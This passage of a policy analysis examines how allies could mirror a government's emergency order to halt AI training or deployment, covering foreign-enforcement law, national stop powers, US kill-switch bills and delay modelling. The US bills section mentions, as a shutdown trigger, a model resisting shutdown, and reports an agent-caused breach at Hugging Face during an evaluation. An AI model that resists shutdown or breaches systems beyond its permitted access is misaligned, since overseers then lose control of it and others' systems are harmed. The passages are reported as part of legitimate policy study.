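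The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 7 October 2025. It held that the exclusion protects foreign states, not a private company that sells them a service, and that Clearview's work was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. The ruling established that British law could apply to Clearview, but it provided no way to collect the fine in New York.

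Clearview has been more responsive to American law. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and others under an Illinois law on biometric data, and agreed to stop selling most private companies across the United States access to its database. The Illinois suit succeeded where the European orders failed because Clearview was subject to the court that would enforce the result. An American mirror order would have the same advantage over a European stop order.

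### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has had similar trouble with 4chan, an anonymous American message board. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign websites that have many users in the UK or that target them. In April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. It got no satisfactory answer, and in October it imposed its first fine on 4chan, £20,000 plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said the company would not pay.

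4chan and the company behind another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands had no force in the United States. They argued that the demands violated their right to free speech and other constitutional rights, and that sending them by email was not proper delivery. Ofcom replied that it is part of a foreign state and therefore immune from such lawsuits.

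Ofcom has more power inside the UK. It can ask a British court to order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with a website, or internet providers to block it. Some foreign services under investigation have themselves blocked British visitors. A government could use similar measures to keep its own population from using a foreign AI model. They would not stop the developer from training the model or serving users elsewhere, so they would offer little protection against a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

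### Different reasons for failure

Neither Clearview nor 4chan involves a court applying the rule against enforcing foreign public law. In Clearview, the British tribunals were deciding how far a British statute extends. 4chan brought the Washington lawsuit, and Ofcom had not asked the court to collect anything. If the judge accepted Ofcom's claim of immunity, the case would end without a ruling on whether the fine is enforceable.

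An order can also fail because of how the government delivers it. In February 2025 Rumble, a video platform based in Florida, and Donald Trump's media company asked a federal court in Tampa to protect them from orders by Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, to remove a user's accounts. The American judge refused an emergency injunction because the companies did not have to obey the orders in the United States. Nobody had served the orders through the channels that the relevant treaties require, or tried to enforce them in the United States.

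A government can fix a failure of service by correcting its paperwork, but this may be difficult for a stop order. The main international treaty on serving documents, the Hague Service Convention of 1965, covers civil and commercial matters, and treaties on mutual legal assistance mostly cover criminal ones. An administrative order to a developer may fall under neither. A European convention of 1977 covers administrative documents, but few states have joined it. A government may therefore need the foreign government's help just to deliver its order formally.

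Serving an order correctly would not overcome the rule against enforcing foreign public law. If the Dutch regulator properly served Clearview and then sued in New York for its €30.5 million fine, it would probably lose because the fine is a penalty owed to a state, like the one Wisconsin tried to collect in 1888. Most American states have also adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties.

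Lawsuits over foreign speech orders often raise several of these problems together. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi objects, with a daily penalty if it failed to comply. Yahoo asked a Californian court to declare the order unenforceable, and won in 2001 on free-speech grounds. The federal appeals court threw out the case in 2006, some judges because they thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French organisations that had obtained the order, and others because they thought it was too early to rule. The lead opinion added that Yahoo was very unlikely to have to pay, because American courts do not enforce foreign penalties. Yahoo had meanwhile banned most such objects from its auctions, and said it had done so for its own reasons.

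### Laws against obeying foreign orders

Britain's blocking law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, lets a minister forbid companies to comply with another country's trade measures if those measures apply outside that country's territory and threaten British trading interests. In August 1982 the government used it against Reagan's pipeline embargo, which also affected Sensor Nederland. It ordered four companies in Britain, including the turbine maker John Brown, to carry out their contracts with the Soviet Union, so they had to break either British or American law.

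The EU Blocking Statute, which the Hamburg court applied to Telekom Deutschland, eases this conflict by letting companies ask the European Commission for an exemption. But adding a foreign law to its annex takes time. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, the Commission adopted a new annex within a month, but the European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object, and the change took effect on 7 August. At that pace, the EU could not have responded to the June 2026 order before the Commerce Department lifted it.

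Acting faster would not have solved the EU's problem, because a blocking law can stop a European company from cutting off a customer but cannot supply a model whose weights are in the United States. A blocking law would matter more in B, where the subsidiary has its own data centre. If B forbade the managers there to follow A's stop order, A could still punish the parent, but the machines might keep running. China's export ban on Nexperia, though not a blocking law, also put a local unit under pressure to side with the local government against its head office.

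Blocking laws do not always protect companies that face conflicting demands from two governments. Such companies usually obey the government they fear more. A French law of 1968, which Parliament strengthened in 1980, forbids people to hand over certain business information for use in foreign proceedings. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that American courts may order companies to produce such evidence anyway. American judges doubted that France would prosecute anyone for complying, and prosecutions have been very rare.

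The United States is now in dispute with foreign regulators itself, mainly over speech. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. Some politicians want to go further. In 2025 a Wyoming legislator took up the GRANITE Act, proposed by Preston Byrne, one of 4chan's lawyers, which would bar the state's courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders and let the targets sue the foreign authorities behind them. Members of Congress have proposed barring foreign officials who censor Americans from entering the country. The State Department adopted a similar visa policy in May 2025 and that December announced bans on five Europeans, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton.

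These measures are about speech, so an order to stop training a model would probably fall outside them. It is less clear whether they cover an order to stop offering a chatbot, because the developer could call the chatbot's answers speech and the order censorship. If Britain or the EU were the first to order an American developer to halt, British or EU officials might face lawsuits or visa bans in the United States unless Washington agreed with the halt.

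## How an ally makes a mirror order under its own law

Even if A's regulator has no case in C's courts, C's government can order the cloud company to stop if it agrees with A and C's law allows the order. C's officials first have to learn of the danger, find a legal power to act, and gather the evidence that power requires. Then they have to write the order, deliver it, back it with a penalty the company takes seriously, and defend it in C's courts.

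### Notice and evidence

A has to reach an official in C who has the power to stop a data centre. A's export-control officials probably know their counterparts in C, but that power may belong to another ministry. A may also want to tell as few people as possible, because a developer that hears of a coming halt can copy its weights to another country. C's officials also need to know which company and which machines to stop, but A may know only that somebody in C is running a dangerous model.

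C then needs evidence. In the June dispute over Fable 5, American officials presented their evidence orally, according to Maldonado, and public accounts of it conflict. A British or Japanese minister who received the same briefing would have had little to put before a judge.

If the evidence comes from intelligence, A will usually want to decide who sees it. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal made the British government publish seven paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain in confidence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. The American government was unhappy. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which lets judges in civil cases consider sensitive evidence without showing it to the other side. A might refuse to share its evidence with an ally that has no such procedure.

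C could also test the model itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Fable 5's safeguards, but only if somebody gives it access. As of October, the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing new models, and it was unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. If it does, allies will have to rely on what American officials tell them.

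### Finding a power and meeting its test

C's ministers need a law that covers the company, the activity and the kind of risk, because an ally's request gives them no legal power. Most existing laws miss at least one of these. A product safety law, for example, may cover selling a model but not training it. If no law fits, C has to pass a new one or make do with an old one, as the Dutch economy minister did when he used a 1952 law on the availability of goods against Nexperia.

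The legal test will usually concern danger to C. A model that could attack A's power grid could probably attack C's too, but C's officials have to reach that conclusion themselves. English courts can quash a decision that a minister has in effect left to someone else. They did so in 1970, after a housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel because the agriculture minister objected. A mirror order whose only stated reason was A's stop order could be challenged on the same ground.

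C may also have to show that the halt is proportionate. Maldonado thinks that before the US government restricts a closed American model, someone should show that open-weight or foreign systems do not already have the dangerous capability. The cloud company in C could make a similar argument about the rival in D. If that rival is about to finish an equally dangerous model, a halt in C may drive away the company's customers without making anyone much safer.

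### Drafting, service and penalties

C's lawyers can borrow A's technical description of the model, but they can copy only the prohibitions that C's law allows. They also have to write the order so that its recipient can carry it out. A cloud company told to "stop training" might not know which of its customers are training models, so its order should list the accounts or machines to disconnect.

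C can easily serve its order on a local cloud company. Service is harder if C's law binds only the developer and the developer's office is in A, because C must then serve the order abroad. A can help by serving the order for C or by compelling the parent company directly.

The penalty has to cost the company more than it would gain by continuing. A fine alone may not deter a developer that expects its next model to earn billions, so C's government may also need the power to enter the data centre, or an injunction from its own courts. Those courts can enforce C's order like any other domestic regulation, even though they would not enforce A's.

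### Review by the ally's courts

A company that receives a mirror order can challenge it in C. Governments also often adopt sanctions at the urging of other governments, and two sanctions cases show what can go wrong.

In 2009 the British Treasury ordered UK financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it suspected of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013 because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond beforehand and could not justify singling it out when other banks posed a similar risk. The bank sued for damages, and the Treasury settled in 2019. A mirror order that stopped A's subsidiary but not a similar local developer could have the same weakness.

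The second case concerned Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU froze his assets because a UN Security Council committee had listed him as linked to al-Qaeda. The committee supplied a summary of its reasons, but the EU had no evidence to support them, and in 2013 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the freeze was unlawful. In 2017, in a case about the Tamil Tigers, the same court held that before the EU bases sanctions on a non-EU country's decision, it must check that the country respected the rights of defence. If A issued its stop order overnight without hearing the company, C could find it difficult to rely on it.

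Courts give governments some latitude. Citing national security, ministers ordered the investment firm LetterOne to sell a British broadband company, and the English High Court rejected the firm's challenge in 2023. A government should have a reasonable chance of defending a mirror order if it has its own evidence and either has listened to the company or has a good reason for not waiting to do so.

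### The European Union

If B and C are EU member states, the obvious power is Article 93 of the AI Act. It lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

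The Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU before it can demand risk reduction. The Act sets no separate test for a withdrawal, except that measures must be necessary and appropriate. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to comment, though the Commission can act sooner in an urgent case. A could share its evidence with the Commission under a confidentiality agreement, which the Act allows with regulators outside the EU. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the measure.

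Article 93 is much weaker against training. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before the provider puts it on the market. The Commission therefore seems to have no power over a company that trains in France and has never offered the model in the EU, even if the training itself is dangerous.

The argument the other way is that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to deal with risks that may come from a model's development, and that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. This probably helps once a model is on sale, because the Commission could then demand changes to further training of the same model. It is less convincing for an unreleased model, since a guideline cannot override an exclusion in the Act.

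Article 93 also does not cover a company that only rents out computers, so the Commission could not use it to make the cloud company in C disconnect its machines. The Commission could require the parent to withdraw a model already on the EU market, but A can compel the parent anyway. Article 93 would not apply to the rival in D until it released its model in the EU.

National authorities can order dangerous AI systems off the market, and a separate procedure can extend one member state's measure to the others. Both apply only to systems on the market, so to stop training, a member state would have to rely on its own security or emergency law, which the AI Act leaves largely untouched.

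### The United Kingdom

Britain has three laws it might use to mirror a stop order, though none was written to halt AI development. One, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, lets a secretary of state (a senior minister) intervene when someone acquires control of a company or an asset. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the acquisition creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. In 2022 ministers used the act to make Nexperia sell most of a Welsh chip factory and to stop the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

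The Manchester case shows that the act covers more than company takeovers. Acquiring a right to use an asset can be enough, and assets include equipment and software. If C is Britain, the parent's rental of computers there might count, and a minister could then order it to stop using them. But a judge might decide that the danger comes from the training rather than the rental. The act would not help against a British rival training on machines it had owned for years. Its maximum penalties are five years in prison for individuals and fines of 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

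Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much broader. It allows emergency regulations when an event inside or outside the country threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. That damage could include loss of life or disruption to energy, communications or health services. The regulations can ban specified activities and authorise the seizure of property, so they could stop training and bind both a developer and a cloud company.

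The King normally makes these regulations on ministers' advice, though a senior minister can make them if waiting would cause serious delay. The emergency must have occurred or be about to occur, the need must be urgent, and existing laws must be inadequate or too slow. A model that A thinks might become dangerous in six months would probably not qualify.

The regulations also need approval from both Houses of Parliament within seven days of being put before them, and they expire after 30 days unless the government makes new ones. They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. No government used Part 2 in its first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, and ministers might hesitate to use it for the first time in response to an ally's concern about an AI system.

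The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend cybersecurity duties to large data centres and let a secretary of state direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. Such a direction could bind the cloud company itself, which Article 93 cannot do. But the bill is about network security, so a minister could rely on it more easily if a model had broken into other systems from the data centre than if its developer was only training it there. Ministers can use the power only once Parliament has passed the bill and the relevant provisions are in force.

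### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages AI development and contains no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance, but it cannot use the act to order a halt. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives the economy ministry, METI, a power much like the one the US Commerce Department used in June. METI can require a licence before a company transfers sensitive technology abroad, and it can notify a particular exporter that the requirement applies to it. A licence requirement could stop a Japanese company from sending a model's weights to D, but the company could keep training and using the model in Japan.

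South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to a stop power. The science minister can investigate an AI company and order it to stop or correct a breach of the act. The act's safety duties cover systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and require developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The minister could therefore issue an order affecting a developer's training if it had ignored those duties, but not if it had followed them, even if A considered its model dangerous.

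The maximum fine for defying such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's president can also issue emergency orders with the force of law, but only in a grave crisis when there is no time to convene the National Assembly. The Assembly must then approve them.

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Who must obey | What it can stop |
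|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction also needs an evaluation | The model's provider | Deployment in the EU, and perhaps further training of a model already on sale |
| UK: National Security and Investment Act | Secretary of state | An acquisition creates a national security risk | People and companies named or described in the order | Training or deployment, if the risk comes from the acquisition |
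| UK: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | The King, or a senior minister | An urgent emergency that existing law cannot handle | Anyone the regulations cover | Training, deployment and supply |
| UK: cyber bill as introduced | Secretary of state | A threat to networks that endangers national security | Regulated companies, including large data centres | Use of the machines, if it is part of the threat |
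| Japan: Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | METI | The technology is on a control list or raises weapons concerns | The exporter | Supply abroad |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Science minister | The company has broken the act | The AI company | The breach |

### The American shutdown bills

The United States would have similar trouble mirroring an ally's order. The export rules that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic govern supply to foreigners, so the department could not use them to stop an American company from training a model at home. Several bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would create a proper stop power, but none had become law by early December.

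The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be a listed type, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

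The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the risk, without warning the developer if the danger was too close to allow it. That order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on new findings. Companies could face penalties of $10 million a day, and people who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

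This could work well as a mirror power. The definition of catastrophic risk does not require the victims to be American, so a threat to British hospitals could qualify. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them, which might include a cloud company. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs.

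An ally might still be reluctant to share its evidence. If the developer asked for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to hand over all the information behind it, with no exception for foreign intelligence. The Secretary also could not use export controls instead, because the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

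The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the Secretary would have no power over those models. The definition refers to a model that "was trained" above the threshold, so a developer could argue that an unfinished model had not reached it yet.

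The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a narrower power. The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths. The order could apply only to a company that offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill lists stopping a model's operation and cutting off users among the possible measures, but does not mention training. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

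This bill would not help an ally that wanted a halt before an incident occurred. Even a real incident might not count if it began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) cites a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. An agent built on OpenAI models caused the breach, which started during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others.

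Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, but in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. The idea has some Republican support beyond Moran. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

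Newer proposals go further. On 19 November three members of the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would create emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December it was a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other proposals that would also let the government block dangerous models: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, though most of its other provisions would take 18 months to start.

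None of these proposals appears to give a foreign stop order special status. The Kill Switch Act and the emergency section of the July FRONTIER Act do not mention foreign orders, and Hashim and colleagues describe no such provision in the newer bills. An American official could treat an ally's order as a warning and perhaps as evidence, but would still have to make every finding the American law required. A government drafting its own stop power could easily leave out foreign orders too, because it is probably thinking about its own companies.

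### What the Five Country ministers agreed

Ministers responsible for security and home affairs in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. These countries already share a great deal of intelligence, so a mirroring arrangement might be expected to start with them. According to the communiqué of the Five Country Ministerial (2026), the ministers discussed which characteristics of an AI model might call for more government scrutiny and compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency.

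Their firmest commitment on AI was to work more closely with industry, including on timely access to frontier models. That access could help with evidence, since a government that can test a model has less need to rely on an ally's word. A shared view of which models are worrying would help too. But the communiqué does not commit any government to warn the others before it issues a stop order, or to consider mirroring one it receives.

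The ministers who met in Sydney may also not be the ones who would sign mirror orders. The Kill Switch Act would give the American power to issue stop orders to Homeland Security, which works with the other four countries' interior ministries. The FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals would give it to the Commerce Secretary, whose department regulates trade and technology. In that case, an Australian home affairs minister who wanted an American mirror order might have to start with officials who took no part in the Sydney discussions.

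## How long mirroring takes

Even a willing ally needs time to make a mirror order, and companies on its territory can keep working until it does. A simple model helps show how much work continues in the meantime and which delays are most worth reducing.

### Delay, coverage and exposure

A state's delay is the number of days between A's decision to call a halt and the moment when work in that state has to stop. If the state's government takes its steps one after another, the delay is the total time they take. For example, if B's officials spend one day getting A's warning to the right minister, five days testing the model, two days hearing the company's objections, and two days drafting and serving an order, B's delay is ten days. The delay is shorter if officials can take some steps at the same time, but many steps have to follow one another, because a company, for instance, cannot respond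 to evidence before it has been gathered.

Coverage is the share of computing power in states whose orders are in force. Only computing power used for the restricted work counts. Exposure measures how much of that work continues. For each state, multiply its share by the number of days it keeps running, then add up the results:

Exposure = s₁ × min(d₁, T) + s₂ × min(d₂, T) + …

Here s is a state's share, d is its delay and T is the length of the period. The term min(d, T) is the smaller of d and T, so a state that never acts counts as running for the whole period. The answer is in full-capacity days, each equal to the work that all the states' computing power does in a day.

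### A 60-day example

Suppose A has 60% of the computing power, B has 20%, and C and D have 10% each. A's order takes effect after one day. B takes ten days to mirror it, C takes 60 because it has to pass a new law, and D never acts. These shares and times are invented, but one day is realistic for A, since the June 2026 order cut off Fable 5's users within five hours.

| State | Share | Delay | Exposure over 60 days | Total coverage once its order is in force |
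|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 day | 0.6 | 60% |
| B | 20% | 10 days | 2.0 | 80% |
| C | 10% | 60 days | 6.0 | 90% |
| D | 10% | Never | 6.0 | No order |
| All | 100% | | 14.6 | |

With no halt, exposure would be 60 full-capacity days. The orders reduce it to 14.6, preventing about three quarters of the work. Coverage is 80% for most of the period and never passes 90%. C and D have a fifth of the computing power but account for 12 of the 14.6 days.

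Delay adds the most exposure in the state with the most computing power. Each day that A waits adds 0.6 to the exposure, while each day that C waits adds 0.1. A might still want to wait so that its allies can act at the same time and developers get no warning. If A waited until day ten, and B and C were both ready by then, exposure would be 15, slightly worse than if A had acted at once. If only B were ready, it would be 20. Waiting therefore makes sense only if it speeds up several allies or stops developers from moving their work.

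The example assumes that only a local order can stop the work in each state. If A's parent company controls all the restricted work in B and C, and stops it on day one, exposure falls to 6.9, nearly all of it in D.

Total exposure also doesn't show whether a particular training run will finish before C issues its order. If a developer in C needs another 30 days to finish a dangerous model, C's order on day 60 comes a month too late to prevent that, however low the total is. A's officials would want to know how long each run has left.

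### When work moves to the slowest state

Some developers will respond to A's order by renting machines in D. Suppose D has enough idle machines to double the restricted work there, and developers from A fill them on day one. A tenth of the total work, which would have stopped after a day, now runs for all 60 days. This raises exposure by 5.9, from 14.6 to 20.5, and coverage never passes 80%.

If half of A's work moved, exposure would reach 32.3, more than half of what it would be with no halt. Coverage would never pass 60%. To take on that work, D would need enough spare machines to run four times as many in total as it was using before. A could also punish its own companies for moving. The smaller shift is therefore more likely at short notice, but even that cancels much of what B's order achieves.

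Companies can increase exposure without moving anything. Those in C know a halt is coming and could rent extra machines while C's parliament debates the law. If they doubled their work until day 60, exposure would rise to 20.6.

### The Japanese and Dutch chip controls

The closest precedent in AI policy is the control of chipmaking equipment. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules covered 11 types of equipment, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and nearly every Chinese chip factory relied on American machines. But The Diplomat (2022) warned that companies such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could start making the machines China needed within months. The United States therefore asked the Japanese and Dutch governments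 for similar restrictions.

| Step | Japan | Days | Netherlands | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the US rules to a political agreement | 27 January 2023 | 112 | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| To a public draft or announcement | 31 March | 63 | 8 March | 40 |
| To the final rules | 23 May | 53 | 30 June | 114 |
| To entry into force | 23 July | 61 | 1 September | 63 |
| Total | | 289 | | 329 |

Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) gives the date of the agreement. Japan took public comments from 31 March to 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The two later Japanese dates come from CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, and the Dutch dates come from the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor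 manufacturing equipment* (2023).

Dutch sales continued after 1 September because the order only required exporters to get a licence. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers. It had licences to ship some of the restricted models until the end of 2023, so the actual delay for those models was about 450 days.

If B and C took that long to mirror an AI halt, they would keep running for all 60 days of the example. Exposure would be 24.6 instead of 14.6, and coverage would stay at 60%.

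### What Chinese factories bought in the meantime

China imported chipmaking equipment worth 63.4 billion yuan ($8.75 billion) in the third quarter of 2023, 93% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode (2023). Imports of lithography equipment nearly quadrupled. This equipment takes six months to a year to arrive, so factories in China had probably ordered most of these imports by March, before either ally published its final rules.

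The Dutch gained most as China shifted its purchases between countries. Laoyaoba's *China's import of chipmaking equipment surge 93% despite curbs* reports that the American share of China's equipment imports fell from 17% in 2021 to 9% that quarter, while the Dutch share rose from about 15% to 30%. Japan's share also fell, although its sales grew. American companies also shipped more of what they sold to China from outside the United States. In 2021, the three largest American equipment makers' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of American equipment exports to China. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, they were 3.1 times that value by 2024, partly because some American controls did not cover goods made abroad.

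The timing of the purchases suggests a rush. Imports from Japan grew fastest in July, when the Japanese rules took effect, and in December, according to DigiTimes. Imports of Dutch lithography equipment reached $1.1 billion in December, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, The Edge Singapore reports. For the whole year, China's equipment imports rose only 14%, to nearly $40 billion, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024).

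In the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributes the Dutch surge to China buying machines "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". CSIS also thinks Chinese factories bought early, citing the heads of ASML and ASM International, who said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought.

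But China was also building many factories for older kinds of chips, which the controls mostly did not cover. ASML's chief financial officer said its shipments to China were for "mid-critical and mature" production. The import totals do not show how many restricted machines got through. The average price of equipment from the Netherlands roughly doubled in 2023, to nearly $30 million, which suggests that some did. DigiTimes links the increase to purchases of more advanced machines.

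A factory can keep using a machine it bought before the controls took effect. A mirror order would be stricter, because it would stop the data centre from running. But a developer that finished its model during the delay would still have the weights, and could copy them to another country before the order arrived.

### Why it took so long

The allies needed 112 days just to agree with the United States, and talks before October 2022 had already failed. Many officials in allied countries saw the American rules as strong-arm tactics, according to The Diplomat, and their companies wanted to keep selling to China. The American think tank CNAS (2026) writes that even allies with the same fears would face a coordination problem, because the restrictions work only if everyone adopts them and no country wants to be the first to give up the Chinese market.

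The governments also had to decide which machines to restrict and faced questions about their legal powers, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023). Emily Benson, an analyst quoted in the article, thought it could take "months or years" for the three countries' rules to match.

Neither ally had to pass a new statute. Japan added 23 items to its export list under its existing Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The Dutch trade minister used an existing decree on strategic goods, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's online archive. Most of the delay therefore came from reaching agreement, working out the details and giving companies notice. Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023) describes the last two months in Japan as a "public awareness period".

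Some members of Congress now want to set a time limit. The MATCH Act, which the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) promoted in April, would give allies 150 days to show progress in matching American equipment controls. After that, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to foreign equipment made with American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* contrasts this with the earlier American practice of acting first and letting the Netherlands and Japan catch up at their own pace. The 150-day limit is still more than twice as long as the whole period in the 60-day example.

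Governments can move much faster when they fear an immediate disaster, as aviation regulators did in March 2019 when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days. Japan and the Netherlands faced no such emergency, and their companies made money from the delay. The 289 days are therefore less useful for predicting a halt that every ally considers urgent than one where allies accept the aim but disagree about how urgent it is or who should bear the cost.

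### Comparing the delay with AI progress

AI models can improve a great deal in 289 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

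*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days). Dividing a delay in days by 110 gives the number of doublings it allows.

| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days (B in the example) | 0.1 | 1.07 times |
| 60 days (C in the example) | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
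| 150 days (MATCH Act) | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| 289 days (Japan) | 2.6 | 6.2 times |
| 329 days (Netherlands) | 3.0 | 8 times |

The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. At this rate, that would grow to about 168 hours after 289 days, or just over four 40-hour working weeks. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found slower progress, with horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, horizons would have doubled only about 1.4 times in 289 days.

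A stop order can quickly go out of date. If C copied A's order after 289 days, several newer models might already have overtaken the one that A feared. C's officials would then need to test those models and perhaps write a different order. A ten-day delay is much less of a problem, because B could probably still use A's evidence.

The number of doublings does not show how much more dangerous the models would become. A model might gain a dangerous ability suddenly, or improve at software without becoming more dangerous. METR's trend also describes what the leading developers achieve without a halt. If A's order stopped 60% of the computing power, the rival in D might not keep up that pace.

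People also disagree about how well the trend reflects ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

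The number of doublings in a delay depends on the growth rate, which is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so 289 days would contain between 2.4 and 2.9 doublings. By contrast, one kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam argues that horizons on OpenAI's internal work have also grown more slowly than the METR trend predicts. But even if they doubled only half as fast as that trend, they would grow about two and a half times in 289 days.

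Doublings of the time horizon are not always equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This matters less for today's best models, whose horizons are well beyond that range.

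### Which delays an emergency could shorten

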